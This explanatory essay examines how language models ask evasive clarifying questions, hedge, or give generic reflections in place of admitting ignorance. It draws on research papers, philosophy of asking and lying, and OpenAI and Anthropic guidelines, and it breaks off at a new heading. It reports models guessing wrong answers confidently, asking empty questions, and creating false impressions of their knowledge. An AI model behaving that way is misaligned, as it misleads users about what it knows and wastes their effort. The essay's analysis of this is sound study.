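# Clarifying questions that hide ignorance: how language models come to ask them, and how to tell them from real requests for information

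## Why a model may lack an answer, and what it can say instead

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes ask a clarifying question before answering, to find out what the user meant or wants. This makes sense when a request is ambiguous and the user can say which meaning they intended. But a model can also lack the answer to a clear request because it lacks a fact or a skill. The user's reply can't supply that, so the straightforward response is to abstain, which means openly declining to answer because the model doesn't know.

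*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) includes a request from a collection of questions about company accounts: "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" (An operating loss carryforward is a past loss that a company can set against later taxable profit.) The request comes with a table that has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The user meant the end of 2019, for which the correct figure is 73,260. The model has that figure in the table and lacks only the year the user meant.

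The other request is for a birthday. In May 2025 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The question is clear, and the user cannot help the model answer it because the user doesn't know the date either.

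### Three sources of uncertainty

*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why a model may be unable to answer, each with its own remedy. If the request is ambiguous, the model should ask a clarifying question. If it lacks a fact or document, it should search. If the task is too hard for it, it should reason for longer, writing out intermediate steps before it answers. The paper's example of ambiguity is a request for the best yoga class "in my city", where the model has to ask which city. If the user writes "New York" instead, the request is clear, and the model needs a list of New York yoga classes.

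They applied these definitions to their test cases by giving a model a request together with documents that contain the answer. If the model failed, they attributed the failure to limited capability. If it succeeded, they discarded some of the documents and retrieved others, and attributed any failure at that point to a missing document. They labelled a request they had made vague as ambiguous if the model failed on it but succeeded when given the clarification. This method identifies the cause of a failure by what fixes it, so one request can fail for different reasons in different models.

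Kalai and colleagues give an example of a task that is too hard for a model. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models read text in chunks called tokens (here D, EEP, SEE and K), which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length, spelled the word out letter by letter and got 1. Longer reasoning doesn't help with the birthday question, where the model has to look up the date or, without a search tool, abstain.

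Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, use two categories instead. Data uncertainty means that the question is ambiguous or leaves something out. Model uncertainty means that the question has a unique answer, but this particular model can't reach it without outside help. Missing facts and excessive difficulty both count as model uncertainty. This division is more useful for judging clarifying questions, because both are knowledge gaps that the user's reply doesn't fill. Data uncertainty is slightly too broad for this purpose, because it includes questions that nobody can answer. Asking the user for details doesn't help with those either, as with Liu and colleagues' example of the weather in 2050.

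A question can also be ambiguous when the model doesn't know the answer to any version of it. "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" has one answer for the recording (Merry Clayton) and another for the tour (Lisa Fischer), and a model may know neither. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) gave six models 1,832 search questions, a little over half of them ambiguous, first as written and then with the ambiguity removed. Removing the ambiguity raised accuracy on the intended meaning from 59.1% to 68.7% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 33.1% to 33.7% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Even a perfect clarifying question would barely have helped Qwen3-8B, because it mostly lacked the facts.

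### Six possible replies

Besides answering, guessing, asking and abstaining, a model can hedge, or weaken a claim with words such as "possibly" or "it depends". It can also offer a generic reflection, a reply that repeats the user's words or feelings back to them and would fit almost any message. The two figures, the date and the question about the period below come from the experiments; the other wordings are illustrations.

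| Reply | Carryforward request | Birthday request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | "73,260." | The correct date in autumn |
| Guess | "131,028." | "15-06." |
| Clarifying question | "Which period are you asking about?" | "Could you clarify which Adam Kalai you mean?" |
| Hedge | "Possibly 73,260, but it depends." | "Possibly some time in June." |
| Generic reflection | "It sounds as though you want a clear picture of the accounts." | "It sounds as though this date matters to you." |
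| "I don't know" | "I don't know the amount." | "I don't know the date." |

"I don't know" is an unhelpful reply to the carryforward request, because the model already has the figure and one question would be enough to identify it. For the birthday, it is the best reply a model without a search tool can give, since a reader can't distinguish a lucky guess from a real answer.

Li and colleagues gave an ordinary model the option to clarify, and it asked for "more context". The user replied that the question was about the operating loss carryforward, which added nothing, and the model wrongly combined the two years to get 131,028. A model they had trained to clarify asked which period the user meant. The user answered "as of December 31, 2019", and the model gave the right figure. Even when a request really is ambiguous, a vague question can fail to get the missing information.

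Real replies also mix the types. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT hedged that the letters can mean different things depending on context, then made up an expansion, "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". They write that a reliable human assistant would have admitted ignorance or asked for context.

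In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. They asked each question once in full and once with its key reference removed, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" On the cut versions, the models asked for the missing information or refused to answer 33.7% of the time. A typical reply was "I'm not sure which team you're referring to—could you provide more context?" They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong.

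The full versions of the questions give better evidence about ignorance. The models answered them 98.3% of the time, although they gave wrong answers to 38.5% of all the questions. Most of the twelve exceptions were multiple-choice questions that had lost their options. So when these five models lacked knowledge, they guessed and hardly ever asked a question. Across both versions, about three quarters of the wrong answers carried no hedge. This is evidence against a general habit of asking instead of admitting ignorance. However, the test conditions favoured answering, because the models were told to answer "accurately and concisely" and had their reasoning turned down or off.

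### How training shapes the replies

*A practical risk framework for large language model use* (2026) outlines two broad stages of a model's training. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word from the words before it. It learns whatever follows a pattern or comes up often, such as grammar and the capitals of countries. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so if it appears in one obituary, or nowhere, the model learns that a sentence about when someone was born should contain a date, but not which date.

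Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this in a simplified setting. A model that has only been pretrained should get arbitrary facts wrong at a rate of at least roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, at least about 20% of the birthdays it produces should be wrong. The result assumes that the model's probabilities match those of its training text, and later training can break that match, for instance by teaching the model to abstain. Newer models know more but still have gaps. In Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper, four leading models of the time correctly answered between 37% and 71% of 4,326 short factual questions.

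The next stage is preference training. People compare or rate replies, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then adjusts the language model towards replies with high predicted ratings. This stage turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant, but it also produces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users.

Reinforcement learning can use any numerical score as a reward, including human ratings. The model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and training makes the above-average attempts more likely. Li and colleagues use five attempts per request. If two score 1 and three score 0, the average is 0.4, and the model shifts towards whatever the two successful attempts had in common, useful or not. The choice of what to reward therefore matters a lot. If "I don't know" gets the same zero as a wrong answer, training favours guessing.

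Training a model to ask questions requires thousands of replies, so researchers use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. In the carryforward experiment, this was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received the original request and a note of what the user meant. Researchers told it to claim no knowledge of the answer, give no numbers or data values, reply only to the one point in question, keep under twenty words, and push back if the question was vague. Baan and colleagues told their simulator to reply "I don't know" when a question was off topic or unanswerable. For unambiguous questions, though, they gave it the reference answer, which a real user would not have, so the model could in principle get the answer by asking for it.

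The quality of the simulator matters too, because a good question can look useless if the simulated user answers it badly. Li and colleagues checked eight ambiguous cases by hand with two smaller simulators. The simulator with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) replied in line with the user's intention in all eight cases, but the one with 3 billion did so in only one. When the user had meant the change from the first quarter to the second, the smaller of the two replied "Fiscal Year 2019".

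### Measuring uncertainty by asking again

A model assigns probabilities to many possible replies to a prompt, and a chatbot usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Sampling several replies to the same prompt, as Kalai and colleagues did with the birthday question, gives a rough picture of the model's uncertainty. Baan and colleagues sample ten and group them by answer.

Entropy measures the spread of the answers. If the answers have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy in bits is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. If ten replies to the carryforward request split evenly between the 2018 figure and the 2019 figure, then $H = -(0.5 \log_2 0.5 + 0.5 \log_2 0.5) = 1$ bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. If all ten agree, the entropy is zero.

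Zero or low entropy does not mean that the model is right. The ten attempts at counting Ds contained only two different answers, so their entropy was at most 1 bit, and every one of them was wrong. High entropy, in turn, does not reveal its cause. Liu and colleagues write the three sources as three separate entropies of the answer $y$, where $x$ is the request, $d$ the relevant documents, $c$ the user's clarification, $\theta$ the actual model and $\theta^*$ an ideal model that could solve the request perfectly:

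- limited capability: $H(y \mid x, d, c, \theta)$, the uncertainty left when the actual model has everything it needs;
- missing knowledge: $H(y \mid x, c, \theta^*)$, the uncertainty left for the ideal model without the documents;
- ambiguity: $H(y \mid x, d, \theta^*)$, the uncertainty left for the ideal model without the clarification.

Nobody has the ideal model, and an actual model's replies mix all three. Their wording can hint at the cause. If some begin "in 2018" and others "in 2019", they probably reflect two readings of the request, whereas contradictory dates given without such a qualifier suggest ignorance. Baan and colleagues found that models have trouble telling these apart in their own samples.

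The wording of a clarifying question doesn't show whether it is a real request for information. Suppose a model responds to the carryforward request with "Could you clarify?" The user says "2019", which reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to zero (a reduction called information gain), and the model reads the figure off the table. The question may well have been the best reply available. Now suppose the model asks the same question in response to the birthday request. The user explains that Adam Tauman Kalai is the computer scientist at OpenAI, but the model is no closer to a date. It has only avoided saying "I don't know". We can't tell from the question alone whether the model wrongly treated a clear name as ambiguous or detected that it had no date and asked anyway.

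## What makes a question sincere, evasive or dishonest

Philosophers disagree about what people normally do when they ask a question. Their accounts therefore imply different answers about what is wrong with an evasive question, such as "Which Adam Kalai do you mean?" when the reply would be useless.

### What people do when they ask

The usual starting point is John Searle, who classified speech acts, the things people do with words, in the 1960s and 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle treats asking as a kind of requesting. Someone who asks the time requests information, much as someone who says "pass the salt" requests salt. The request is sincere if the speaker wants the answer, usually because they don't have it. Searle allows for exam questions, where a teacher who knows the answer wants the pupil to show that they know it.

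Lani Watson surveyed people about what counts as a question. Her survey describes a schoolteacher called Sarah in short scenes, and participants say whether each one contains a question. *On asking* (Flamini, 2026) reports the results. Between 4,850 and 5,953 people judged each scene below. Where the percentages for a scene add up to less than 100, the remaining participants were unsure.

| What Sarah does | "Question" | "No question" |
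| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks colleagues how many countries there are, because she wants to know | 95% | 3% |
| Puts out ten pencils for a pupil, takes two away and asks how many are left | 84% | 12% |
| Looks up an unfamiliar word in a dictionary | 81% | 14% |
| Searches Google for a butcher on a friend's behalf | 72% | 20% |
| Looks both ways before crossing a road | 66% | 28% |
| Asks a rude colleague about last week's meeting, knowing he hasn't read the minutes | 62% | 29% |
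| Silently wonders how big the universe is | 53% | 35% |
| Mutters "morning, how are you" to the same rude colleague, whom she dislikes | 38% | 54% |
| Sees the rain and exclaims "will it ever stop raining" | 35% | 58% |

Watson concludes that a question is an act of seeking information. In Watson's example, Sarah seeks information at the roadside without speaking, but isn't seeking any when she mutters "how are you". Watson also argues that people recognise questions independently of their answers (*What is a Question?*, The Philosophers' Magazine).

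This theory has trouble explaining the scene in which Sarah asks about last week's meeting. She already knows that her colleague hasn't read the minutes, yet most people say she asked a question. Watson replies that an act can seek information even when the motive is something else, in this case to embarrass him. Flamini objects that, by the same reasoning, "how are you" would be a real question when Sarah says it to be polite, and so would "will it ever stop raining" when she says it to complain. Most participants say these aren't real questions.

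Drawing on Searle, Flamini argues that an utterance is a real question only if it aims to get the other person to answer. Sarah wants her colleague to answer when she asks him about the meeting, but not when she mutters "how are you" to him in the corridor. A real question is sincere if the speaker wants the answer in order to settle something open in their own mind, or wants to open it in someone else's, as with the pencils. This account fits the majority's answers in every scene, but 38% of people heard a question in "how are you" and 29% heard no question in the staff meeting.

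An evasive question such as "Which Adam Kalai do you mean?" passes Flamini's test for being a real question because it invites an answer. If it fails at all, it fails because it is insincere. A model that has no doubt about who the user means is unsure only of the date, and the user's reply can't settle that.

Habgood-Coote (2025), in *Asking a Question is a Proposal in Shared Inquiry*, drops the requirement that the speaker be curious. On this account, a speaker who asks a question proposes a plan in which the speaker, the hearer or both find the answer, so that everyone in the conversation ends up knowing it. A teacher can ask for the capital of Mali without pretending not to know it. Frederick Douglass asked an audience in 1852 what the Fourth of July was to the American slave, and then answered the question himself. David Hilbert presented a congress of mathematicians in 1900 with problems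 that nobody there could solve. Two carpenters who only need to get a job done can ask each other whether some planks are the right length without either being curious.

This account suits clarifying questions best. A model that asks "2018 or 2019?" proposes that the user supply the year and the model supply the figure. Habgood-Coote argues that requests also bind the person who makes them. If Sarah says "pass the salt" and then knocks it out of your hand, you can fairly complain that she broke a commitment, as well as that she was rude. A model that asks "Which Adam Kalai?" but has no date to give has proposed a joint task knowing, or able to know, that it can't do its part. The account also applies whether or not a language model can be curious.

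### Why ignorance is not enough

Several philosophers defend the ignorance norm, which Willard-Kyle states in *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry*: people should inquire into a question only if they don't already know its complete answer. The idea goes back to Plato, who wrote that someone who knows a thing has no need to inquire into it. Ordinary speech supports it too, since "I know it's snowing, but is it snowing?" sounds absurd.

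Habgood-Coote discusses a counterexample in which a surgeon knows which kidney to remove but still does well to ask before cutting. Habgood-Coote's own version of the norm allows this, because it requires only that the speaker and hearer don't yet have common knowledge of the answer. (Common knowledge means that both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on.) Likewise, a model that is fairly sure of the date could still ask "You mean the end of 2019?" before it fills in a tax form.

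The bigger problem is that the ignorance norm permits evasive questions. In the birthday conversation, the user asks when Adam Kalai's birthday is, and the model asks which Adam Kalai the user means. The model doesn't know the date, so it complies with the norm when the norm is applied to the user's question. But it lacks a fact about the world, and the user can only tell it what they meant. If the model already knows who they meant, asking "Which Adam Kalai?" does break the norm.

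But a model can get around this by asking something it really doesn't know, such as "What do you need the date for?" If the user says it's for a birthday card, the model has learned something but still doesn't know the date. The question even meets Flamini's sincerity condition if the model is curious about the reason.

Willard-Kyle adds a knowledge norm, under which inquirers must know that their question has a true answer. For example, a detective shouldn't ask who committed a murder without enough evidence that a murder took place. This norm rules out some questions based on invented ambiguity. "Do you mean the elder or the younger Adam Kalai?" has no true direct answer if there is only one Adam Kalai. The birthday card question has a true answer, so the norm doesn't exclude it.

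Falbo proposes a more useful norm for this purpose in *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*: people shouldn't inquire into a question once it is rational for them to be sure that inquiring will bring no improvement on it. Improvement includes learning the answer, becoming more confident of it, understanding the subject better, and finding out that the question rested on a mistake.

Under Falbo's norm, people should stop pursuing a question once they can be sure of getting nowhere. Falbo gives three examples of people who break it. Savannah asks her cat whether he is happy, although she knows cats don't speak English. Duff, a baker, spends hours trying to find out exactly what the first loaf of bread weighed, although he knows no record of it exists. While waiting to see her doctor, Marla studies her own brain scans for hours without knowing how to read them. All three are ignorant and their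 questions have true answers, so the ignorance norm and the knowledge norm allow them to carry on.

Marla is the closest match for a model with a knowledge gap. The answer may be in the scans, but she lacks the skill to see it. If a friend asked her for a diagnosis, asking what the friend meant by "diagnosis" wouldn't help.

Falbo's norm needs two changes before it works for clarifying questions. One is that it should concern improvement on the user's original request rather than on the question the inquirer asks. A model that asks "What do you need the date for?" can improve on that question without getting any closer to answering the request.

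The other difficulty is the word "sure", because there is nearly always some chance that a reply will help. The user might remember that the birthday is in autumn, which would narrow 365 possible days to about 91. Falbo defends this lenient standard, mainly because children, beginners and researchers often learn by asking confused questions, but accepts that practical reasons can count against an inquiry when the likely gain is tiny. Those reasons are stronger for a chatbot, because the user came for an answer and has to do the work of replying, so a remote chance that the reply will help isn't enough to justify asking.

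### Empty questions and evasive questions

A question is empty if the user's reply doesn't help the model answer the request. By this test, asking "2018 or 2019?" about the carryforward is useful, but asking which Adam Kalai the user means is empty.

A clarifying question isn't empty if it leads the model to spot a mistake in the request, because being better able to answer includes being able to correct the request. For example, one of Falbo's characters wonders why Bertrand Russell quit smoking, when he never did.

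Whether a question is empty depends on the reply an honest user would give if they understood it. Otherwise a good question would count as empty whenever somebody misread it, as one of the small user simulators did in the carryforward experiments. Vague questions are harder to classify. When the untrained model asked for "more context", the simulated user only repeated the topic. Another user might have mentioned the year, so the question was poor but not clearly empty.

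This definition doesn't depend on what information the model has about itself, so a model can ask an empty question in good faith. A question is evasive only if it is empty and the model asks it instead of admitting ignorance when it was able to do so. The question "I don't know his birthday, but which Adam Kalai do you mean, in case I can suggest where to look?" isn't evasive, because it includes the admission. If nothing in the model registers that it lacks the date, it wasn't able to admit that, so its question isn't evasive either. If the model answers "I don't know" to the same request when someone offers that as an option, that is one sign that it was able to admit its ignorance. Experiments are needed to determine whether models register their ignorance in this sense.

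Some cases put pressure on these definitions.

A Socratic tutor asks questions to which the tutor knows the answers. The pupil's reply about the pencils doesn't help the tutor work out ten minus two, so by the letter of the definition the question is empty, but it does no harm. It isn't evasive, because the tutor has no ignorance to admit, and it isn't a clarifying question, because it is about pencils and not about what the pupil meant. A model that has tried a pupil's calculus problem and failed is a harder case. "What do you think the first step should be?" sounds like good teaching. If the pupil's suggestion helps the model make progress, the question was useful. If no suggestion would have helped and the model could have said that it was stuck, the question was evasive, and the pupil probably won't notice.

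A counsellor who asks "How did that make you feel?" usually owes the client no answer, since the client came to talk. But if the client asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, a counsellor who doesn't know and only replies "What worries you about that?" is asking an evasive question. To apply the definitions, we therefore have to decide what the person requested, which is sometimes debatable. A client who asks about medicines, for example, may want reassurance as well as a fact.

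A model may also know neither what the user means nor the answer. Suppose a user asks about the female singer on "Gimme Shelter", and the model doesn't know who sang on the recording or on the tour. "Do you mean the recording or the tour?" addresses a real ambiguity that the user can resolve, but the question is empty because the model can't name either singer. Asking could still help the user form a clearer question to take elsewhere, but the model can offer the same benefit without asking: "The recording and the tour had different singers, and I don't know either of them." Whether a question is empty also depends on the model's tools. If the model can search, the user's reply helps it by identifying which singer to look up.

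The last case is a model that sincerely but wrongly thinks a request is ambiguous. A user asks for the capital of "Georgia, the country", and the model asks whether they mean the US state. If the model knows both capitals, its question wastes a turn but hides no ignorance. If it doesn't know the country's capital and has no internal signal that it doesn't, the question is empty and mistaken. It becomes evasive only if the model could have admitted that it didn't know. These three cases need different remedies. A model that invents ambiguities has to get better at reading requests, but that won't help a model that asks because it would otherwise have to say "I don't know".

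### The argument that evasive questions mislead

The argument that an evasive question is dishonest, and not just unhelpful, runs like this:

1. By asking a clarifying question before it answers, a model implies that the user's reply would make an answer possible.
2. When the question is evasive, no reply would make an answer possible, and the model is in a position to know that.
3. The user believes what the model implied, and spends effort on a reply.
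4. So the model has given the user a false belief, at the user's expense, when it could have said "I don't know".

The support for premise 1 is that a speaker who takes the implication back baffles the listener. If someone said, "Which Adam Kalai do you mean? I can't tell you his birthday either way," the obvious response would be to ask why they wanted to know which one.

Wiegmann, in *Is lying morally different from misleading?*, describes Dennis, who is going to a party and hopes that his annoying friend Rebecca will stay away. When she asks whether he's going, he says "I have to work." He does have to work before the party, but Rebecca concludes that he isn't going. Philosophers call this an implicature, something that a speaker conveys without saying it. Dennis could have cancelled it by adding "but I'll go afterwards". A model can cancel the implicature of a clarifying question with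 a short admission, as in "I may not have this, but which Adam Kalai do you mean?", which sounds natural and doesn't give the user false hope of an answer.

Premise 2 holds for evasive questions by definition, but it doesn't hold for every empty question, because a model that has invented an ambiguity may be unable to detect that the reply is useless. The argument therefore doesn't show how often models mislead people in this way.

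Premise 3 is the weakest. Some users may hear "Could you clarify?" the way most participants in Watson's survey heard "how are you", as a formula that means very little. A user who has answered many pointless follow-up questions may no longer expect anything from them. The model then doesn't deceive the user, although it still wastes their time if they reply. The argument is stronger for specific questions such as "Do you mean the recording or the tour?", which suggest that the model has an answer ready for each option.

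#### "A question asserts nothing"

One objection is that a clarifying question can't be a lie because it doesn't assert anything. Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?* sets out the widely accepted view that a liar has to assert something they disbelieve. The philosopher Andreas Stokke also holds that questions can't be lies, though he thinks they can mislead.

In *Can a Question Be a Lie?*, Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) tested whether ordinary speakers would call a question a lie. Participants read insincere questions that took for granted something the speaker believed to be false and wanted to convey, and they judged these questions to be lies. They still did so when they could choose "misleading" or "deceiving" instead, so they weren't calling the questions lies for lack of a better word. They made the same judgement about commands, exclamations and wishes that took a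 falsehood for granted.

By that standard, some evasive questions are lies. "Do you mean the elder or the younger Adam Kalai?" presupposes that there are two, so a model that represents only one of them would be conveying something it has reason to reject. "Could you clarify?" is more like what Dennis said, because it presupposes almost nothing and only its implicature is false.

*Lies are assertions and presuppositions are not* (2024) argues that taking something false for granted isn't lying, because lying requires an assertion. Surveys of how people use the word "lie" can't settle the dispute by themselves. The four-step argument doesn't depend on the answer, since it concludes that evasive questions mislead, and Stokke agrees that questions can do that. The distinction between lying and misleading matters more to anyone who writes rules for models, because a rule that only forbids lying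 may not cover evasive questions.

#### "A model has no intentions"

Another objection is that deceiving someone requires an intention to deceive them, and a language model has no intentions. Philosophers disagree about whether even human liars must intend to deceive, as Viebahn's chapter explains. Misleading someone in the ordinary sense doesn't require an intention either, since a fuel gauge stuck at "full" misleads the driver.

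The fuel gauge example shows that people can be misled without anyone being dishonest, so this reply is not enough. A better one starts from what the question is for. Habgood-Coote notes that some theorists define speech acts by their function, so they would define asking by what it normally does, which is to draw out what the hearer knows, rather than by the speaker's aim. We can describe a trained model's questions in the same way without assuming that the model has wishes. If training strengthened the habit of asking because users' replies led to correct answers, the questions serve to get information, but if it did so because graders scored a question above "I don't know", they serve to avoid a low score.

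Habgood-Coote also suggests that insincere asking may have more to do with a person's reasons for asking than with a lack of curiosity. Under the functional account, a model has a rough equivalent of reasons, which researchers can investigate by changing its rewards or knowledge and seeing whether its questions change.

It is fair to call a model evasive if it detects its own ignorance and asks a clarifying question anyway. Calling it dishonest usually implies that it also deserves blame, and the definitions don't settle whether a model can.

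### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, separates two kinds of error. The assistant may misunderstand what the user wants. To prevent this, it should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. The assistant may also understand the task but make a mistake in carrying it out, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. The remedies for this include avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty.

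This is close to the distinction between ambiguity and a knowledge gap. Under these instructions, a model that doesn't know Adam Kalai's birthday should say it is uncertain, and a model that can't tell which Adam Kalai the user means should ask. Neither instruction covers a model that does one when it should do the other.

The *Model Spec* also ranks its rules by how easily other instructions can override them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi's commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "ask clarifying questions when appropriate" and "express uncertainty" as guidelines, the lowest rank. "Do not lie" is one rank higher, at user level. If Stokke is right that questions can't be lies, the rule against lying in that version doesn't apply to an evasive question, and only the weaker guidelines do.

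OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a later update to the Model Spec, dated 18 August 2026, that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Judging by its title, that section is where a rule about admitting ignorance would belong. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the document as a target for the company's models and doesn't claim that they already meet it.

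Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which the company uses to train its model Claude. It treats ignorance as a matter of honesty. Claude should have calibrated uncertainty, meaning confidence that matches the evidence, and should acknowledge when it lacks relevant knowledge. The constitution also rules out deliberately vague or noncommittal answers given to avoid controversy or placate people.

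An evasive question only partly fits that description. It is noncommittal, but its purpose is to avoid admitting ignorance, and there may be no controversy to avoid or person to placate. The constitution's rule against deception fits better because it covers false impressions that Claude creates through misleading implicature. The rule therefore applies to "Could you clarify which Adam Kalai you mean?" whether or not a question can be a lie.

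The constitution's rules on assertion are less helpful. As thezvi notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, they exempt what Anthropic calls performative assertions, such as playing devil's advocate. A clarifying question isn't an assertion of any kind, so whether it is honest depends on the broader rule about false impressions.

The same evasive question would be a misapplied remedy under OpenAI's October 2025 text and a small deception under Anthropic's constitution. The constitution's rule concerns false impressions that Claude tries to create, so applying it requires knowing whether the model had recognized its ignorance before it asked.

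## Hedges and generic reflection as substitutes for "I don't know"

A model that doesn't know Adam Kalai's birthday can avoid admitting it without asking a question, either by hedging or by offering a generic reflection. A hedge gives a weak answer, while a generic reflection gives none and only restates the subject. A clarifying question also gives no answer, but it leaves the user to do the next piece of work.

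These differences affect how easily a user can notice the evasion. A user who replies to an empty question and still gets no answer has some reason to suspect that the model never had one. A hedge is harder to notice because it takes no extra turn, and "it depends" stays true whatever the answer is. A reflection invites the user to keep talking, so the conversation can move away from the original request. Like a question, a hedge or reflection is evasive when it replaces an "I don't know" that the model could have given.

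### When a hedge is honest

Many hedges are honest. If a model is unsure who sang on "Gimme Shelter", "probably Merry Clayton" is a better answer than her name alone. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) includes a scoring guide that credits "might" and "it depends" when they limit a claim, but does not credit filler. However, a phrase can limit a claim and still misrepresent what the model knows. To detect this, we have to compare the wording with the model's actual uncertainty.

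Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to do this. They ask a model a question, sample twenty more answers to it, and count how many contradict the first. The model's confidence $c$ in a claim is 1 minus the share of contradictions. The claim's decisiveness $d$ is the probability that a reader would give it, judging only from the reply. Another language model makes both judgements. For a reply with $n$ claims, the score is

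$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i - c_i|.$$

Suppose a model answers "15 June" to the birthday question, and 18 of the 20 further samples give other dates, so its confidence is 0.1. If it states the date flatly, $d$ is about 1 and the reply scores 0.1. If it words the answer so that a reader gives the date a 10% chance, the reply scores 1. Hedging an answer that the model gives every time also lowers the score.

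To compare models, Yona and colleagues sorted replies into ten bands by confidence and averaged across the bands. A model that states everything flatly scores about 0.5. With ordinary instructions, the GPT and Gemini models of the time scored between 0.52 and 0.57, because they didn't hedge at all. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the best result to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra, but the hedges were still only weakly related to confidence. The models sometimes hedged answers they gave consistently and flatly stated answers they gave inconsistently.

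The averaged score can reward uninformative hedging. A model that attaches "it's possible" to every answer has a $d$ of 0.5 every time. If its confidence levels are evenly spread, the average gap between $d$ and $c$ is 0.25, so the model scores 0.75. That is higher than every model in the 2024 study, even though its hedges contain no information about which answers to trust. The average alone therefore can't distinguish honest hedges, which change with the model's confidence, from evasive ones that are equally vague whatever the model knows.

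### Training models to hedge faithfully

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models to match their hedges to their confidence. For each of 5,654 factual questions, they sampled ten answers and estimated the model's confidence in each one from its agreement with the others. They then added a matching phrase from a fixed scale, such as "possible" for confidence between 0.4 and 0.55, "quite likely" for 0.7 to 0.8, and "certain" for above 0.9, and trained the model on its own answers with these hedges added. The method doesn't require the correct answers because it teaches the model only to report its uncertainty.

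On new questions from the same collection, scores rose from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79. Asking the untrained models to hedge raised scores only to 0.55–0.59. For the largest model, the improvement carried over to two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

Uniformly vague replies would score about 0.75, so those numbers need support from the replies themselves, which do vary. The largest model's replies rated it "very likely" that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*, which most of its samples agreed on, and "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley directed *Two of Us*, where its samples named several people. But 54% of this model's replies to the test questions described their own answer as "impossible" or "almost impossible". A reader would take "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed *Two of Us*" as a confident denial, when it actually reflects ignorance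 of who directed the film, which "I don't know" would express more clearly.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) went further in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They rewarded models for giving a numerical confidence that matched how consistent their sampled answers were, with extra weight for good attempts where the model also correctly predicted how close this match would be. Another model then turned the numbers into words. On a revised version of the score, two 8-billion-parameter models reached between 0.82 and 0.84, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 using Eikema and colleagues' method. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even when instructed to reflect on their confidence.

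Faithful hedging only requires the certainty a model expresses to match the consistency of its sampled answers. A model that gives the same wrong answer twenty times is therefore faithful when it sounds certain. Readers also interpret "possible" and "likely" differently, as *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out, so no fixed scale suits everyone.

### What a hedge tells the reader

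Hedges help readers spot wrong answers, but only a little. In the experiment with full and cut questions, Sadi and colleagues found hedges in 11.1% of right answers and about a quarter of wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, a reader judging only by the strength of the wording would pick out the wrong one 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Removing the key reference from a question barely changed how often the models hedged their wrong answers. The models mentioned the missing context or stated what they had assumed in only 5.7% of their answers to cut questions.

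*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) grouped models' statements of what they knew by the words they used, and found that hedged statements were less often right. A Qwen model was right 79.9% of the time when it wrote that it was confident, 41.7% when it wrote "I believe" or "likely", and 28.3% when it wrote "not sure" or "possibly". A Llama model's accuracy followed the same order. But the Qwen model used no such words in 67% of its answers, and only 58.7% of those were right, which looks more like failing to mention uncertainty than hiding behind hedges.

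A hedge can match the model's confidence and still mislead the user about the cause of the doubt. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, contrast "It depends on what you meant by X" with "I do not recall X". Both express doubt, but the first attributes it to the request and the second to a gap in the model's knowledge. If a model has no date for Adam Kalai and could have admitted that, replying "It depends on which Adam Kalai you mean" is an evasive question phrased as a statement. If it has mistaken a clear name for an ambiguous one, the same reply is an honest error. The score from 2024 treats the two cases alike because it measures how much doubt a reply conveys, not what the doubt is about.

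Training can also teach a model to hedge in ways that don't reflect what it knows. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. This would often score well, since models know less about obscure people. Researchers could detect the shortcut by asking about rare names the model knows well and checking whether it still hedges.

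### Vague language after preference training

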